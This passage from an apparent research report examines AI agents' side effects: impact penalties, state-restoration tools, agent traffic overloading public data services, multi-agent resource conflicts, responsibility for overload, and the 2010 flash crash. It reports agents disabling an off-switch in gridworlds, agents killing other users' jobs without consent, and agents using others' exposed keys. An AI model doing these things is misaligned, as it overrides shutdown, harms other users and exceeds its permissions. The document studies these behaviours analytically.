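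The scaled penalty is this amount divided by the total the agent could attain by doing nothing. The agent loses the scaled penalty multiplied by a weight, λ. Suppose the user starts with 80 dollars and there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 point: keeping 50 dollars in the account, keeping 30 dollars, and being able to edit the note. The first payment leaves 60 dollars and all three goals attainable, so there is no penalty. The second leaves 40 dollars and makes the 50-dollar goal unattainable, so the scaled penalty is 1/3. At the default weight of 0.67, the agent loses about 0.22 points.

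The formula penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Their auxiliary goals were random, and in one gridworld as few as five were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could get it out. A version that compared only a single step still disabled the off-switch, because the benefit came later.

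Both measures are limited for accounting purposes because they are defined by what the agent could still reach or achieve. An unwanted message that takes two minutes of a stranger's time but removes none of the agent's options adds little or nothing to the penalty. A loss to someone else counts fully only when the designer includes it among the goals.

### What became of these measures

Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of possible states, which Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge is impractical beyond gridworlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that these measures also need a system whose state can be observed, while advanced agents work in settings that nobody can observe in full. An agent with a web browser, for example, can reach more states than anyone could list, and most of them are on other people's computers.

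Work on language-model agents has mostly handled side effects in other ways. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes tests that expose risky actions, programs that block hard-to-reverse commands, and labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. The labels are advisory under the Model Context Protocol, so a tool's owner can label it wrongly and an agent can ignore the label.

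*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but accepts any scoring function in place of the Q-values, which avoids calculating what the agent could achieve for every goal. It also adjusts the weight during use to keep the rate of violations within a limit, whereas Turner and colleagues fixed the weight in advance. Abrich suggests returning to the original purpose and subtracting a penalty from the training reward when the agent makes unrequested changes. That looks feasible in AppWorld, where the database is small enough to compare in full, but Abrich trained no model, and whether the method would work is unknown.

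### Saving and restoring an agent's surroundings

The tests above count a change whether or not anyone could reverse it. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, added a recovery drill and counted data as lost only if the database's own recovery tools could not bring it back. Using six small models and default settings, they found permanent losses in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite but in none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. The 15% figure somewhat overstates the damage, since in more than half of the trials with a loss, agents had destroyed only a backup copy of one table. The researchers had also cleared the MySQL log that might have allowed a recovery. The drill still shows how much the result of a mistake can depend on the system where it happens, as it did when Railway's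 backups saved PocketOS's data.

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs alongside an existing harness and is designed to make everything an agent touches recoverable. It creates "statepoints", which are saved versions of the agent's surroundings that the user, the harness or the agent can return to. It handles the local and remote parts of a statepoint differently.

The local part consists of the files and running programs inside a sealed container on the user's machine. Planarian waits for current commands to finish, freezes the container, and saves the memory and files that have changed since the last statepoint. Much of this happens while the language model generates its next step, so it causes little delay.

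Planarian can't freeze or copy a remote service that belongs to someone else, so it places a proxy program between the agent and the service to record how to reverse each command. Before a command changes a database, the proxy saves the old contents of the rows it will change, and afterwards it saves the keys of the affected rows. It sends these steps and the command to the database as a single transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. To go back, Planarian reverses the commands from newest to oldest, restoring old values and deleting added rows, and then restores the local part. The saved rows amount to a state difference that contains only the agent's own changes, though Guo and colleagues use them for recovery, not measurement.

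The agent keeps its memory of what happened. Planarian shows it which statepoint it has returned to and how earlier attempts from there turned out. Otherwise, the agent might assume that a file it had created still existed, or repeat an earlier mistake.

Guo and colleagues replayed recorded commands with and without Planarian to measure how much time it adds. It added about 1% to the total time on nine system administration tasks, less than 3% on 16 software configuration tasks, and 3% on 50 tasks with a remote database. Saving a full copy each time added 20% and 59% on the first two sets. Agents can also use Planarian for trial and error by going back to an earlier state. In a Mario game, an agent with Planarian scored 15 times as high as one without it.

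The proxy's main limit is which actions it can reverse. Guo and colleagues built it only for SQL, the standard language for database commands, and it rejects any command it can't undo. Sending an email can't be undone, so a proxy that applied this rule strictly would block it. Planarian can also split a run into branches to try alternatives, but only one branch may use a remote service unless that service supports separate copies.

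Planarian also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. Suppose an agent mistakenly lowers a shop's stock count from 10 to 8, and a customer then buys one, leaving 7. The correct repair would set the count to 9, but restoring the saved row sets it to 10, which erases the customer's purchase. The starting-state baseline has the same problem, but here the system acts on the error, so the repair itself harms the shop's records.

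### Effects that leave nothing to compare

Some effects do not appear in a state difference. An agent that only reads data changes no rows, so a comparison of the Medicare statistics portal before and after OpenAI's agent got in might have found nothing. A comparison also misses any change that the agent reverses before the second copy is made. If the agent makes a private file public for ten minutes and then makes it private again, the two copies match, even though anyone could have downloaded the file in between.

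In Khurdi's review board example, someone can reset the field that the agent changed so that the database looks as it did before, but the board still never gave its approval. Khurdi therefore classes the agent's action as irreversible, alongside deletions and messages sent to outsiders.

These tests can detect only the effects of messages that their designers chose to simulate. Pysklo and colleagues left automatic notifications out of their replicas because the agent can't see them and they don't affect its score. But a notification may be the only effect on the person who receives it. A test that records Ana's second alert shows only that the app created it. In a live app, she may have read the alert and replied, and deleting the alert's row would not undo that.

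The second payment is harder still to reverse once Ana has spent it. If the app restores its records and takes back 20 dollars she no longer has, her account is overdrawn, and the user's loss becomes a loss for Ana, who did nothing wrong. The simulated Ana in a test never spends anything. Each agent also has its own copy of the apps, so its actions never make other customers wait longer or pay more.

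## Many agents drawing on one limited service

A website, database or booking system can answer only so many requests at a time, so one user's requests can slow down or block another's. Each request may be a valid one for public data, and any harm comes from the total load.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of how the harm grows. Suppose a service can handle an average of 100 requests a minute, requests arrive at random, and some take longer than others. In the simplest standard model, the average time to get an answer is 1/(100 − λ) minutes, where λ is the average number of requests arriving per minute. That is 1.2 seconds at 50 requests a minute, 6 seconds at 90 and a full minute at 99.

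An extra request also delays other users' requests, by an average total of λ/(100 − λ)² minutes, but its sender experiences only its own wait. The total delay to others is 1.2 seconds at 50 requests a minute, 54 seconds at 90, and 99 minutes at 99.

### Counted requests and uncounted costs

Between 13 April and 19 June 2026, AI agents made more than 16,500 scans of the statistics service of the UN Conference on Trade and Development, looking for public data on subjects such as food trade. Rowan H-J (2026), in *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, traced the scans through the link-scanning service urlquery and considers it "highly likely" that the agents were OpenAI's. The scans averaged about 243 a day, or one every six minutes. Some may have sent several requests, and the scans may have come in bursts, but the average load was probably light for a public statistics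 service.

*Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that the UN service turned away 82 requests under a rate limit, a cap on how often a caller may send requests, and that the requests kept coming. The UN did not immediately respond to a request for comment from The Wall Street Journal, and neither account gives a cost to the UN. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing.

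A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University recorded agents requesting a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. Nolan, who attributes this finding to the researcher Kenneth DeGraff, mentions no cost to the university and doesn't say how long the requests took to arrive. The period matters as much as the number. If 30,000 requests were spread evenly over a month, the site would receive one every minute and a half, but over ten minutes it would receive 50 a second, which could bring down a small site. The requests would also have distorted the university's statistics for anyone using them to see what people were reading.

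A much larger burst hit a US Education Department website on 17 June. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 200,000 requests, an average of over two a second across the whole day. More than 10,000 of them carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of the tagged requests used settings that matched one question in a public test of web research. The question is which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of racial harassment. Answering it takes about eight numbers, two for each state, so the agents must have fetched the same ones repeatedly.

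Even this seems to have done the department no harm. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that its reviews had found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases". But the requests had gone through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches and saves pages on request, just as the requests to the UN had gone through urlquery. These intermediaries also use computing power on every request. Opening a page in a browser, as urlquery does, may well take more computing power than looking up a number, so the larger burden may have fallen on a party that neither the agents nor the data's publisher had any dealings with.

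The best evidence of harm to other users comes from the Wikimedia Foundation. In May, its Wikidata Query Service, which answers complex questions from a database of facts, had a partial outage. Reuters' *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that agents had visited millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries. Sabah's *Wikipedia’yı çökerten gizem çözüldü* (2026) dates the outage to 7 May and states that the agents caused it, while Reuters describes them only as "possibly tied" to it. To establish the cause, the foundation would need to know whether the service would have stayed up without the agents' queries. OpenAI could be more definite about the July outage of its internal package server because it ran both the server and the agents.

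The foundation also has figures on automated traffic in general, though most of it comes from crawlers rather than agents. Crawlers are programs that copy pages in bulk, often to train AI models. In April 2025 the foundation reported that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. Per page view, bots generated about three and a half times as much of that traffic as people did. Popular pages take fewer resources to serve because copies are stored close to readers, while bots also request obscure pages that have to come from the main data centres. The number of requests can therefore be a poor guide to the load they create. Tens of thousands of requests for one news page at Vanderbilt may have created less load than a few hundred difficult database queries would have.

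Sabah reports the foundation's complaint that heavy agent traffic raises server and staff costs for smaller organisations working in the public interest. These costs may be among the last that OpenAI adds to its inventory. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it was still prioritising the most serious incidents while expanding its work to "lower-risk cases, including sending excessive numbers of queries to sites".

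### One agent for each user, or one for all

None of these hosts could observe what would have happened if the agents had coordinated their requests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in simulation, using 77 scenarios in which several people want something from the same limited resource. It compared a team in which each person has their own agent with a "coordinator", a single agent that serves everyone. It tested up to five models per setting: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. In the teams below, agents could send each other messages.

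| Setting | What the users share | Measure of success | Opus 5: team / coordinator | Sonnet 5: team / coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | An overnight budget for using AI models | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% / 64% | 12% / 32% |
| Software release | One or two machines that test code before a deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 81% / 92% | 78% / 93% |
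| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% / 84.3% | 65.3% / 74.2% |
| Group orders and bookings | A food order or a trip with a fixed total | One user's specific request honoured | Coordinator about twice as high | Coordinator about twice as high |

The research computing setting most closely resembles a shared online service. Four to sixteen researchers each give an agent a queue of jobs. In one scenario, the jobs would use 288 million tokens, the units of text by which vendors meter AI models, but the budget is 100 million. The agents can start, shrink or cancel jobs, and each agent's user tells it how much their jobs matter. When the agents could not message each other, the teams' scores fell to 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5.

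Larger teams scored worse, and the strongest statistical link was with spending on jobs that never finished. Overuse was only part of the problem, though, because many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted at some point fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%.

Some agents also killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent. The GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The group's total can therefore improve while one user loses a night's work, and an inventory that recorded only the total would omit that loss.

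The problem in the group orders was mostly timing. In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed it, but the agent had read the request before placing it in only 47–67% of those runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73.1% of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the check.

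The clinic results have less to do with scarcity. Sonnet 5's agents often offered urgent patients a waiting list or advice instead of a same-day appointment, and Opus 5's agents often booked them for a later day. Clearer instructions raised the teams' success rates to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above their coordinators' rates. Separate agents therefore don't always make the group worse off, and part of the original gap came from how the agents interpreted their job.

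The main limit of the simulation is that Paliskara and colleagues wrote the conflicts into the scenarios, with help from language models, so the results don't show how often users' requests conflict in practice. They also assigned each computing job a value, which let them calculate the best possible result, but a real host has no list of such values. They scored the main outcomes mechanically from the logs, but used a Claude model to judge consent and had not checked its judgements against those of humans. The experiments also had no human teams, so they don't show whether people sharing the same budget would have done better than their agents.

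Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the research computing teams at every size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. But a lead is possible only where someone has authority over the whole group, and nobody has that authority over unrelated operators whose agents query the same public database.

### When every agent makes the same choice

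Agents can also overload a service because they reason alike. *Adaptive Load Balancing*, a 1995 study, simulated agents that chose among several shared resources. Agents did worse when they pooled their data on how busy each resource was, because they all sent their jobs to the same lightly loaded resources and quickly overloaded them.

Copies of one language model are even more alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete at most eight jobs. Groups using a model called Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.12 when every agent in a group received the same extra number in its prompt, and rose to 7.25 when each received a different number. Different numbers also raised Gemini's average from 5.04 to 7.25, but did not help Haiku, whose agents made the same choice every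 time.

Total demand hardly changed between the two conditions with numbers. Across 24 groups, Sol's agents chose option A 160 times when the numbers were the same within each group and 158 times when they differed. Yet no group completed all eight jobs when the numbers were the same, and nine did when they differed, because the choices were spread differently across the groups. An operator may therefore be able to reduce its load on others without sending fewer requests, for example by giving each agent a different random delay.

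### Dividing responsibility for an overload

Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a minute and three agents with different operators use it at once. Agent A sends 60 requests a minute, B sends 50 and C sends 30. The total is 140, which is 40 more than the service can handle.

We first treat any overload as one harm, as when a service crashes. Without A the total would be 80, and without B it would be 90, so removing either one would prevent the overload. Without C the total would be 110, which is still an overload. Under the but-for test, A and B are therefore causes and C is not.

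One way to divide the harm among the agents is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share out the gains from cooperation. Imagine the agents joining the service one at a time, and record how much harm each adds when it joins. An agent's share is its average over every possible order. Three agents have six possible orders:

| Order of joining | Agent that tips the service into overload | Excess requests added by A | By B | By C |
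|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| A, C, B | B | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| B, A, C | A | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | A | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | B | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | A | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **A ½, B ½, C 0** | **15** | **15** | **10** |

In the first row, A's 60 requests fit. B brings the total to 110, which overloads the service by 10 requests, and C adds 30 more. If any overload counts as one harm regardless of its size, A and B each cause it in three of the six orders, so each is responsible for half of the harm and C for none.

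Now suppose the service stays up and turns away the 40 requests it can't handle, so that the harm is the number of excess requests. The shares become 15, 15 and 10. C's share is now a quarter of the harm, although it sent the same 30 requests as before. The but-for test is less useful with this definition. Removing A alone would prevent all 40 excess requests, as would removing B alone, and removing C alone would prevent 30. These figures add up to 110, although there were only 40 excess requests.

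Whether C's operator owes anything therefore depends on the definition of harm, which someone has to choose before the calculation starts. The first definition suits a crash, like the outage of the Wikidata Query Service, and the second suits refusals, like the 82 requests that the UN service limited. Neither covers delays to requests that did get through.

The results also depend on which agents count as separate parties. Suppose A's operator splits its work between two agents that send 30 requests each. If any overload counts as one harm, removing either agent leaves 110 requests, which is still an overload, so B becomes the only but-for cause. In the Shapley calculation, the operator's combined share falls from a half to a third, while C's rises from zero to a sixth. If the harm is the number of excess requests, the same split raises the operator's share from 15 to about 18.3. Grouping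 agents by operator before calculating avoids these changes, but the host must then know which agents share an operator.

If C's 30 requests came from people reading the website, then under the second calculation they would be responsible for 10 of the 40 excess requests, even though they were using the site as its owner intended. If the host thinks readers deserve priority, which the calculations cannot determine, it could instead reserve 30 requests a minute for them and divide the harm between the agents. Either agent alone would fit within the remaining 70, but together they exceed it by 40, so each would be responsible for 20.

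### Rate limits, charges and quotas

A rate limit requires the least knowledge. The host has to recognise a caller, usually by its internet address or access key, and count its requests, but it doesn't need to know who the caller is or what the requests are for. However, a limit on each caller doesn't limit the total. A cap of 60 requests a minute would have allowed every request from A, B and C. A cap of 33 would have reduced the total to 96, but it would also hold A to 33 when nobody else was using the service. Agents can get around such a cap by using several addresses or an intermediary, and a host that blocks the intermediary also blocks its other users.

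Like Pigou's tax, a charge for each request gives operators a reason to send fewer. The host needs a way to collect payment and an estimate of the harm a request does to others, but it doesn't need the operator's name if credit is prepaid. Setting the price is difficult because that harm changes with the load. In the queueing example, an extra request delays other users 45 times as much at 90 requests a minute as at 50. A flat price would be too high at quiet times or too low at busy ones. A price that changed with the load would fix this, but public bodies often publish data free so that people who can't pay can use it, and any charge would work against that. Charges can also fall on the wrong person. When agents used other people's exposed keys to get FBI crime statistics, a charge per request would have been billed to the owners of the keys.

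A quota gives each operator a fixed share of the service, however many agents it runs. This prevents an operator from gaining capacity by splitting its work, as A's operator did, but it requires the most knowledge, because the host has to connect every request to an operator. Much agent traffic is anonymous, and identifying its owner can take weeks. Even if the host could identify every operator, it would have to decide how large each share should be. In the research computing scenario with a budget of 100 million tokens, equal quotas would give each of the four users 25 million. A user whose urgent job needed 40 million could not finish it, even if another user left most of their share unspent. To set better quotas, the host would need to know how much each job mattered, and users who wanted a larger share would have a reason to exaggerate.

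## The 2010 flash crash and the effect of one selling program on prices

Just as an extra request slows a busy service for everyone else, a large sale in a market leaves fewer buyers for other sellers. The best-studied case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US stock-index prices fell about 5% in five minutes and recovered nearly all of the loss within half an hour. Regulators traced the start of the crash to a computer program selling futures for a mutual fund company.

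The program followed one fixed rule. Unlike some trading programs today, it could not choose a different action or learn from what happened, so it was not an AI agent in today's sense. This makes the case easier to study in some ways. Investigators knew the program's rule, had data on every futures trade, and found the seller within 12 days. Yet regulators, the exchange and academics have never agreed on how much of the crash the program caused.

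### Futures, order books and liquidity

A stock-index future is a contract whose value follows a share index. The program sold a type called the E-mini, which trades only on an electronic market run by CME Group in Chicago. One contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, or $55,000 when the index is at 1,100 points. Investors who own shares and fear a fall in prices can hedge by keeping the shares and selling futures, because the seller of a future gains when the index drops.

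The market works through an order book, a list of offers that no one has accepted yet. Suppose the best buy orders are for 100 contracts at 1,100.00 points, 100 at 1,099.75 and 100 at 1,099.50. Someone who sells 250 contracts at once fills the first two orders and half of the third. The next seller, who has 50 contracts to sell, gets 1,099.50 instead of 1,100.00. The difference of $25 per contract, or $1,250 in all, is an external effect of the first sale.

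The depth of the book is the number of contracts waiting in it. Liquidity is how easily people can trade without moving the price, and it depends largely on depth. If 10,000 buy orders had been waiting at 1,100.00, the first sale would not have lowered the price the second seller received.

### The afternoon of 6 May

The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. The commissions themselves took no position on its conclusions.

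Prices had been falling for much of the day on news of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The staff did not name the company, but press reports identified it as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

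The program's target each minute was to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly this used up the order. If 20,000 contracts traded in one minute, the target for the next was 1,800, and if 100,000 traded, it was 9,000.

Some of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold a position for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought futures and sold the matching shares to profit from the gap between the two prices, which spread the fall in futures prices to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon tried to sell what they had bought, but too few other buyers were left, so these traders passed the same contracts back and forth among themselves.

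| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | The futures price falls about 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 buy orders remain; the exchange's automatic safeguard pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the futures price soon starts to recover |
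| 2:51 | The program finishes |
| 3:08 | The futures price is nearly back to its level before the drop |

Many individual shares had their worst minutes after the futures had begun to recover. According to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), trading firms told SEC staff in interviews that summer that they had suspected an error in their data because prices were moving so fast. They could not trade safely on wrong data, and many did not want to trade even if the data were right, so they cut back or stopped.

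Meanwhile, falling prices triggered stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once it drops below a price its owner has chosen. With so few genuine buyers left, some sales went through against stub quotes, which are bids of about a cent that trading firms post without expecting anyone to accept them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

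### The regulators' case

The staff concluded that the sale overwhelmed a market already short of buyers. The order book data clearly support the claim of a shortage. According to Berman, buy orders for about 100,000 contracts were waiting at the start of the day, and fewer than 50,000 remained by mid-afternoon, before the program sold anything. By 2:40 there were 15,000, and at the low there were about 1,000.

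Connecting the fall to the program was harder, because the program sold more than twice as fast while the price was recovering. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before 2:45 and the other 40,000 in the six minutes after. Berman's explanation is that the sale affected the price mainly through other traders. The CFTC examined the trading second by second and concluded that the sale had changed their behaviour after a delay of a few minutes. This is plausible but difficult to test, since it depends on a judgement about what thousands of other traders would have done without the sale.

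If the company had sold nothing, buyers would have had about 35,000 fewer contracts to absorb before the low, and prices would probably have fallen much less at that moment. Some other large sale might still have hit the same thin market an hour later.

There is somewhat better evidence for a narrower claim, that the same sale would have done little damage if the company had spread it over several hours. The staff found that the company had sold as many contracts once before, using methods that took account of price and time, and that the earlier sale took more than five hours. One comparison with a different day is weak evidence, but it suggests that the missing limits in the program's rule mattered more than the size of the order.

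Not everyone was persuaded by the staff report at the time. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, described the program as the shock that hit an already nervous market, but wrote that "there was no one culprit". Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, complained that the staff had produced impressive graphs but few convincing explanations.

### The exchange's objection

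CME Group (2010) responded the day after the staff report came out. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. The selling company accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. CME Group emphasised the bad news from Europe and described the sale as a legitimate hedge carried out in the usual way. It had an obvious interest in defending the sale, because the staff report traced the start of the crash to its market, but its figures are consistent with the regulators' own.

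The 1.3% figure is the least informative because it includes trading from hours when nothing was wrong. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, put trading between 2 and 3 p.m. at about 1.6 million contracts, and the sale was 4.7% of that.

The 5% figure is a stronger objection, but it is a share of a total that includes every contract fast traders passed among themselves. When traders exchange 27,000 contracts and end up holding only 200 more, volume is high but almost nobody has taken on lasting risk. The company's contracts had to end up with someone willing to keep them. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses account-level data to show that in the minutes leading up to the crash, investors building up short positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors building up long positions bought. The program sold about that many contracts before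 2:45.

The news from Europe easily passes the but-for test, because without it the company might not have hedged and more buyers would have been in the market. But it does not explain why prices fell and recovered so quickly. The futures price stopped falling when the exchange paused trading for five seconds, although Greece's finances had not improved in that time. The pause gave buyers time to place orders, which suggests that a brief shortage of buyers caused most of the final plunge.

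### Fast traders and arbitrageurs

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this by sorting more than 15,000 accounts according to how they traded. They classified the 16 most active short-term accounts in the three days before the crash as high-frequency traders. This group's combined net holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts during those three days or on the day of the crash, and the relationship between its trading and price changes was the same during the crash as before it.

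Kyle, who co-wrote the study, concludes in his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that these holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash. The fast traders first slowed the fall by buying, then made it worse by selling, including about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause. Had none of them traded, the gap of 30,000 contracts would still have existed.

The slides also describe an indirect effect that holdings do not capture. The fast traders increased the volume by trading back and forth, and the selling program sold faster because it tied its sales to volume. Without the fast traders, the program might have sold more slowly and moved the price less. If so, the crash came partly from the interaction of two kinds of program, each working as its owners had designed it to.

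This study probably has the best data in the dispute, covering every completed trade in a market with only one venue. The data leave out orders that never led to a trade, so the study cannot show how many buyers withdrew. It is also not an independent check on the regulators, because several of its authors had worked for the CFTC and the staff report drew on an early version of the paper. The paper states that its comparison of holdings and prices does not establish which caused the other.

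Kirilenko and colleagues summarise an argument by Menkveld and Yueshen that the link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. If the link had held, arbitrageurs would have kept buying futures while they were cheaper than the fund, and the futures price would probably have fallen less. This seems a reasonable explanation of why the fall was so deep, but it doesn't explain what started it.

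Analysts also disagree about the type of orders the company placed. The market data firm Nanex argued that the company never placed an order that would trade immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately. The difference matters because an order that waits in the book for a buyer puts less direct pressure on the price than one that takes the best available bid. Menkveld and Yueshen's finding deserves more weight because they studied the company's own trading.

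### The charges against Navinder Sarao

On 21 April 2015, the US Department of Justice brought 22 charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. The main allegation was spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them. Spoofed sell orders make it look as if many traders want to sell, so others lower their prices. According to the charges, Sarao had orders worth about $200 million in the E-mini book shortly before the crash, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them.

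At $55,000 each, $200 million is about 3,600 contracts, or a twentieth of the fund company's order. But comparing the sizes understates the possible effect of spoofing, because fake orders work by being visible to other traders. CME Group publishes the orders waiting at the ten nearest prices on each side of the market, while nobody outside the fund company knew how much it still had to sell.

Without Sarao's orders, the program would still have run in a market that had been losing depth since the morning. More buyers might have stayed, but nobody has shown how many. The authorities dated the manipulation back to 2009. If they were right, similar orders had been in the market on other days without causing a crash, so spoofing alone was not enough to cause one. It could still have been necessary in combination with the afternoon's other events.

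Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, so there is little doubt that the fake orders existed. The evidence that they caused the crash is much weaker. The CFTC said Sarao was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance in the order book, which was one of the conditions for the crash. In response to the charges, CME Group (2015) said that it and the regulators had already concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. This claim is hard to reconcile with the staff report, in which the crash begins with a sale of futures.

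### How traders estimate market impact

Market impact is the change in a price caused by someone's own orders. Nobody can observe it directly for a single order, so trading firms estimate an average from records of many past orders. They measure how far the price moved while each order was being filled, counting a rise as positive for a purchase and a fall as positive for a sale. Price movements unrelated to the orders go in both directions, so they tend to cancel out over enough orders.

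Measuring how much an order moves the price takes many orders. Suppose prices typically move 2% in a day (the daily volatility), and each order takes a day to fill and moves the price by 0.2%. The effect of one order is then a tenth of the ordinary daily movement. Averaging 400 orders reduces the random part to 2% ÷ √400 = 0.1%, half the size of the effect, which is about where a statistician would start to trust the estimate.

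A common summary of such estimates is the square-root rule:

Impact = constant × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

With a constant of 1 and a volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%. An order for 9% moves it by 2% × √0.09 = 0.6%, so an order nine times as large has three times the effect. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2016) note that their theory of trading costs is compatible with either a square root or a straight line. A straight line that gives the same 0.2% for the smaller order would give 1.8% for the larger one, three times as much as the square-root rule. The choice of formula therefore matters most for very large orders, which are also the rarest in the data.

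The sale in the flash crash was 1.3% of that day's volume, which implies a price impact of about 0.23% under the rule. But volume that day was more than double its usual level. The sale was 3.1% of the average daily volume over the previous three days, about 2.4 million contracts, which implies an impact of 0.35%. Prices actually fell about 5%, 14 times the larger estimate.

The formula describes average price impact, so it cannot establish that the program caused only a fourteenth of the fall, as a defender of the fund company might argue. It does not include time and gives the same answer for 75,000 contracts sold in 19 minutes as for 75,000 sold in five hours, but the regulators objected specifically to the speed. Its constant also comes mostly from days with a normal order book, which makes it a poor guide to the low, when the book had about 1% of the buy orders it had held that morning.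 The crash was more than 20 times the typical five-minute movement, which is about 0.23% at a daily volatility of 2%.

The rule could also err in the other direction and overstate a firm's effect on prices. Investors often sell, as the fund company did, because of bad news that is pushing prices down anyway. A firm that compares its sales with the price movements that followed will attribute some of the effect of the news to its own orders.

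In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) try to improve on conventional estimates of price impact by adjusting for how quickly trading happens in different markets. They explain that, by conventional estimates, selling 5% of average daily volume should have only a modest effect on prices. Their model predicts much larger effects, and roughly matches the crash of October 1987 and the fall in January 2008, when Société Générale was selling off a rogue trader's positions. The 2010 fall was larger than even this model predicted, which Kyle and Obizhaeva take as a sign that rapid selling increases the temporary part of the price impact. This fits the regulators' account, but anything else unusual that afternoon, including spoofing or a broken link between markets, would have left the same gap between the predicted and actual falls.

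### Transfers and real losses

When someone sells a share for less than it is worth, the buyer gains what the seller loses. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, to distinguish it from direct harms such as factory smoke. In the order book example, the second seller received $1,250 less for 50 contracts, and the buyers paid $1,250 less.

Most of the measurable damage on 6 May was a transfer from some investors to others. Schapiro (2010), in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, estimated that the crash triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders. If they had all sold at 10% below the day's closing price, the investors would have lost more than $200 million. Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, offered this loss figure as an illustration, not a measurement. The people who bought those shares would have gained the same amount. The transfer still matters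 to those who lost, and here the money probably went mostly from individuals who had tried to protect their savings to traders who were watching the market closely.

The much larger figures in the press apply the fall in price to every share in existence, although most shares did not change hands that afternoon. InvestmentNews' *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?*, for example, reports that the crash erased $862 billion in equity value. Someone who owned shares at 2:40 and did not trade until the market had recovered lost almost nothing.

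Cancelling the most extreme trades reversed some of the transfers, but the 60% cut-off was arbitrary. If a share was trading at 40 dollars at 2:40, someone who sold it at 15 dollars got it back because the price had fallen by more than 60%, but someone who sold it at 20 dollars lost 20 dollars to the buyer. Procter & Gamble was down 36% at its lowest point, well inside the limit, and Berman reports that almost 500,000 of its shares changed hands in that minute.

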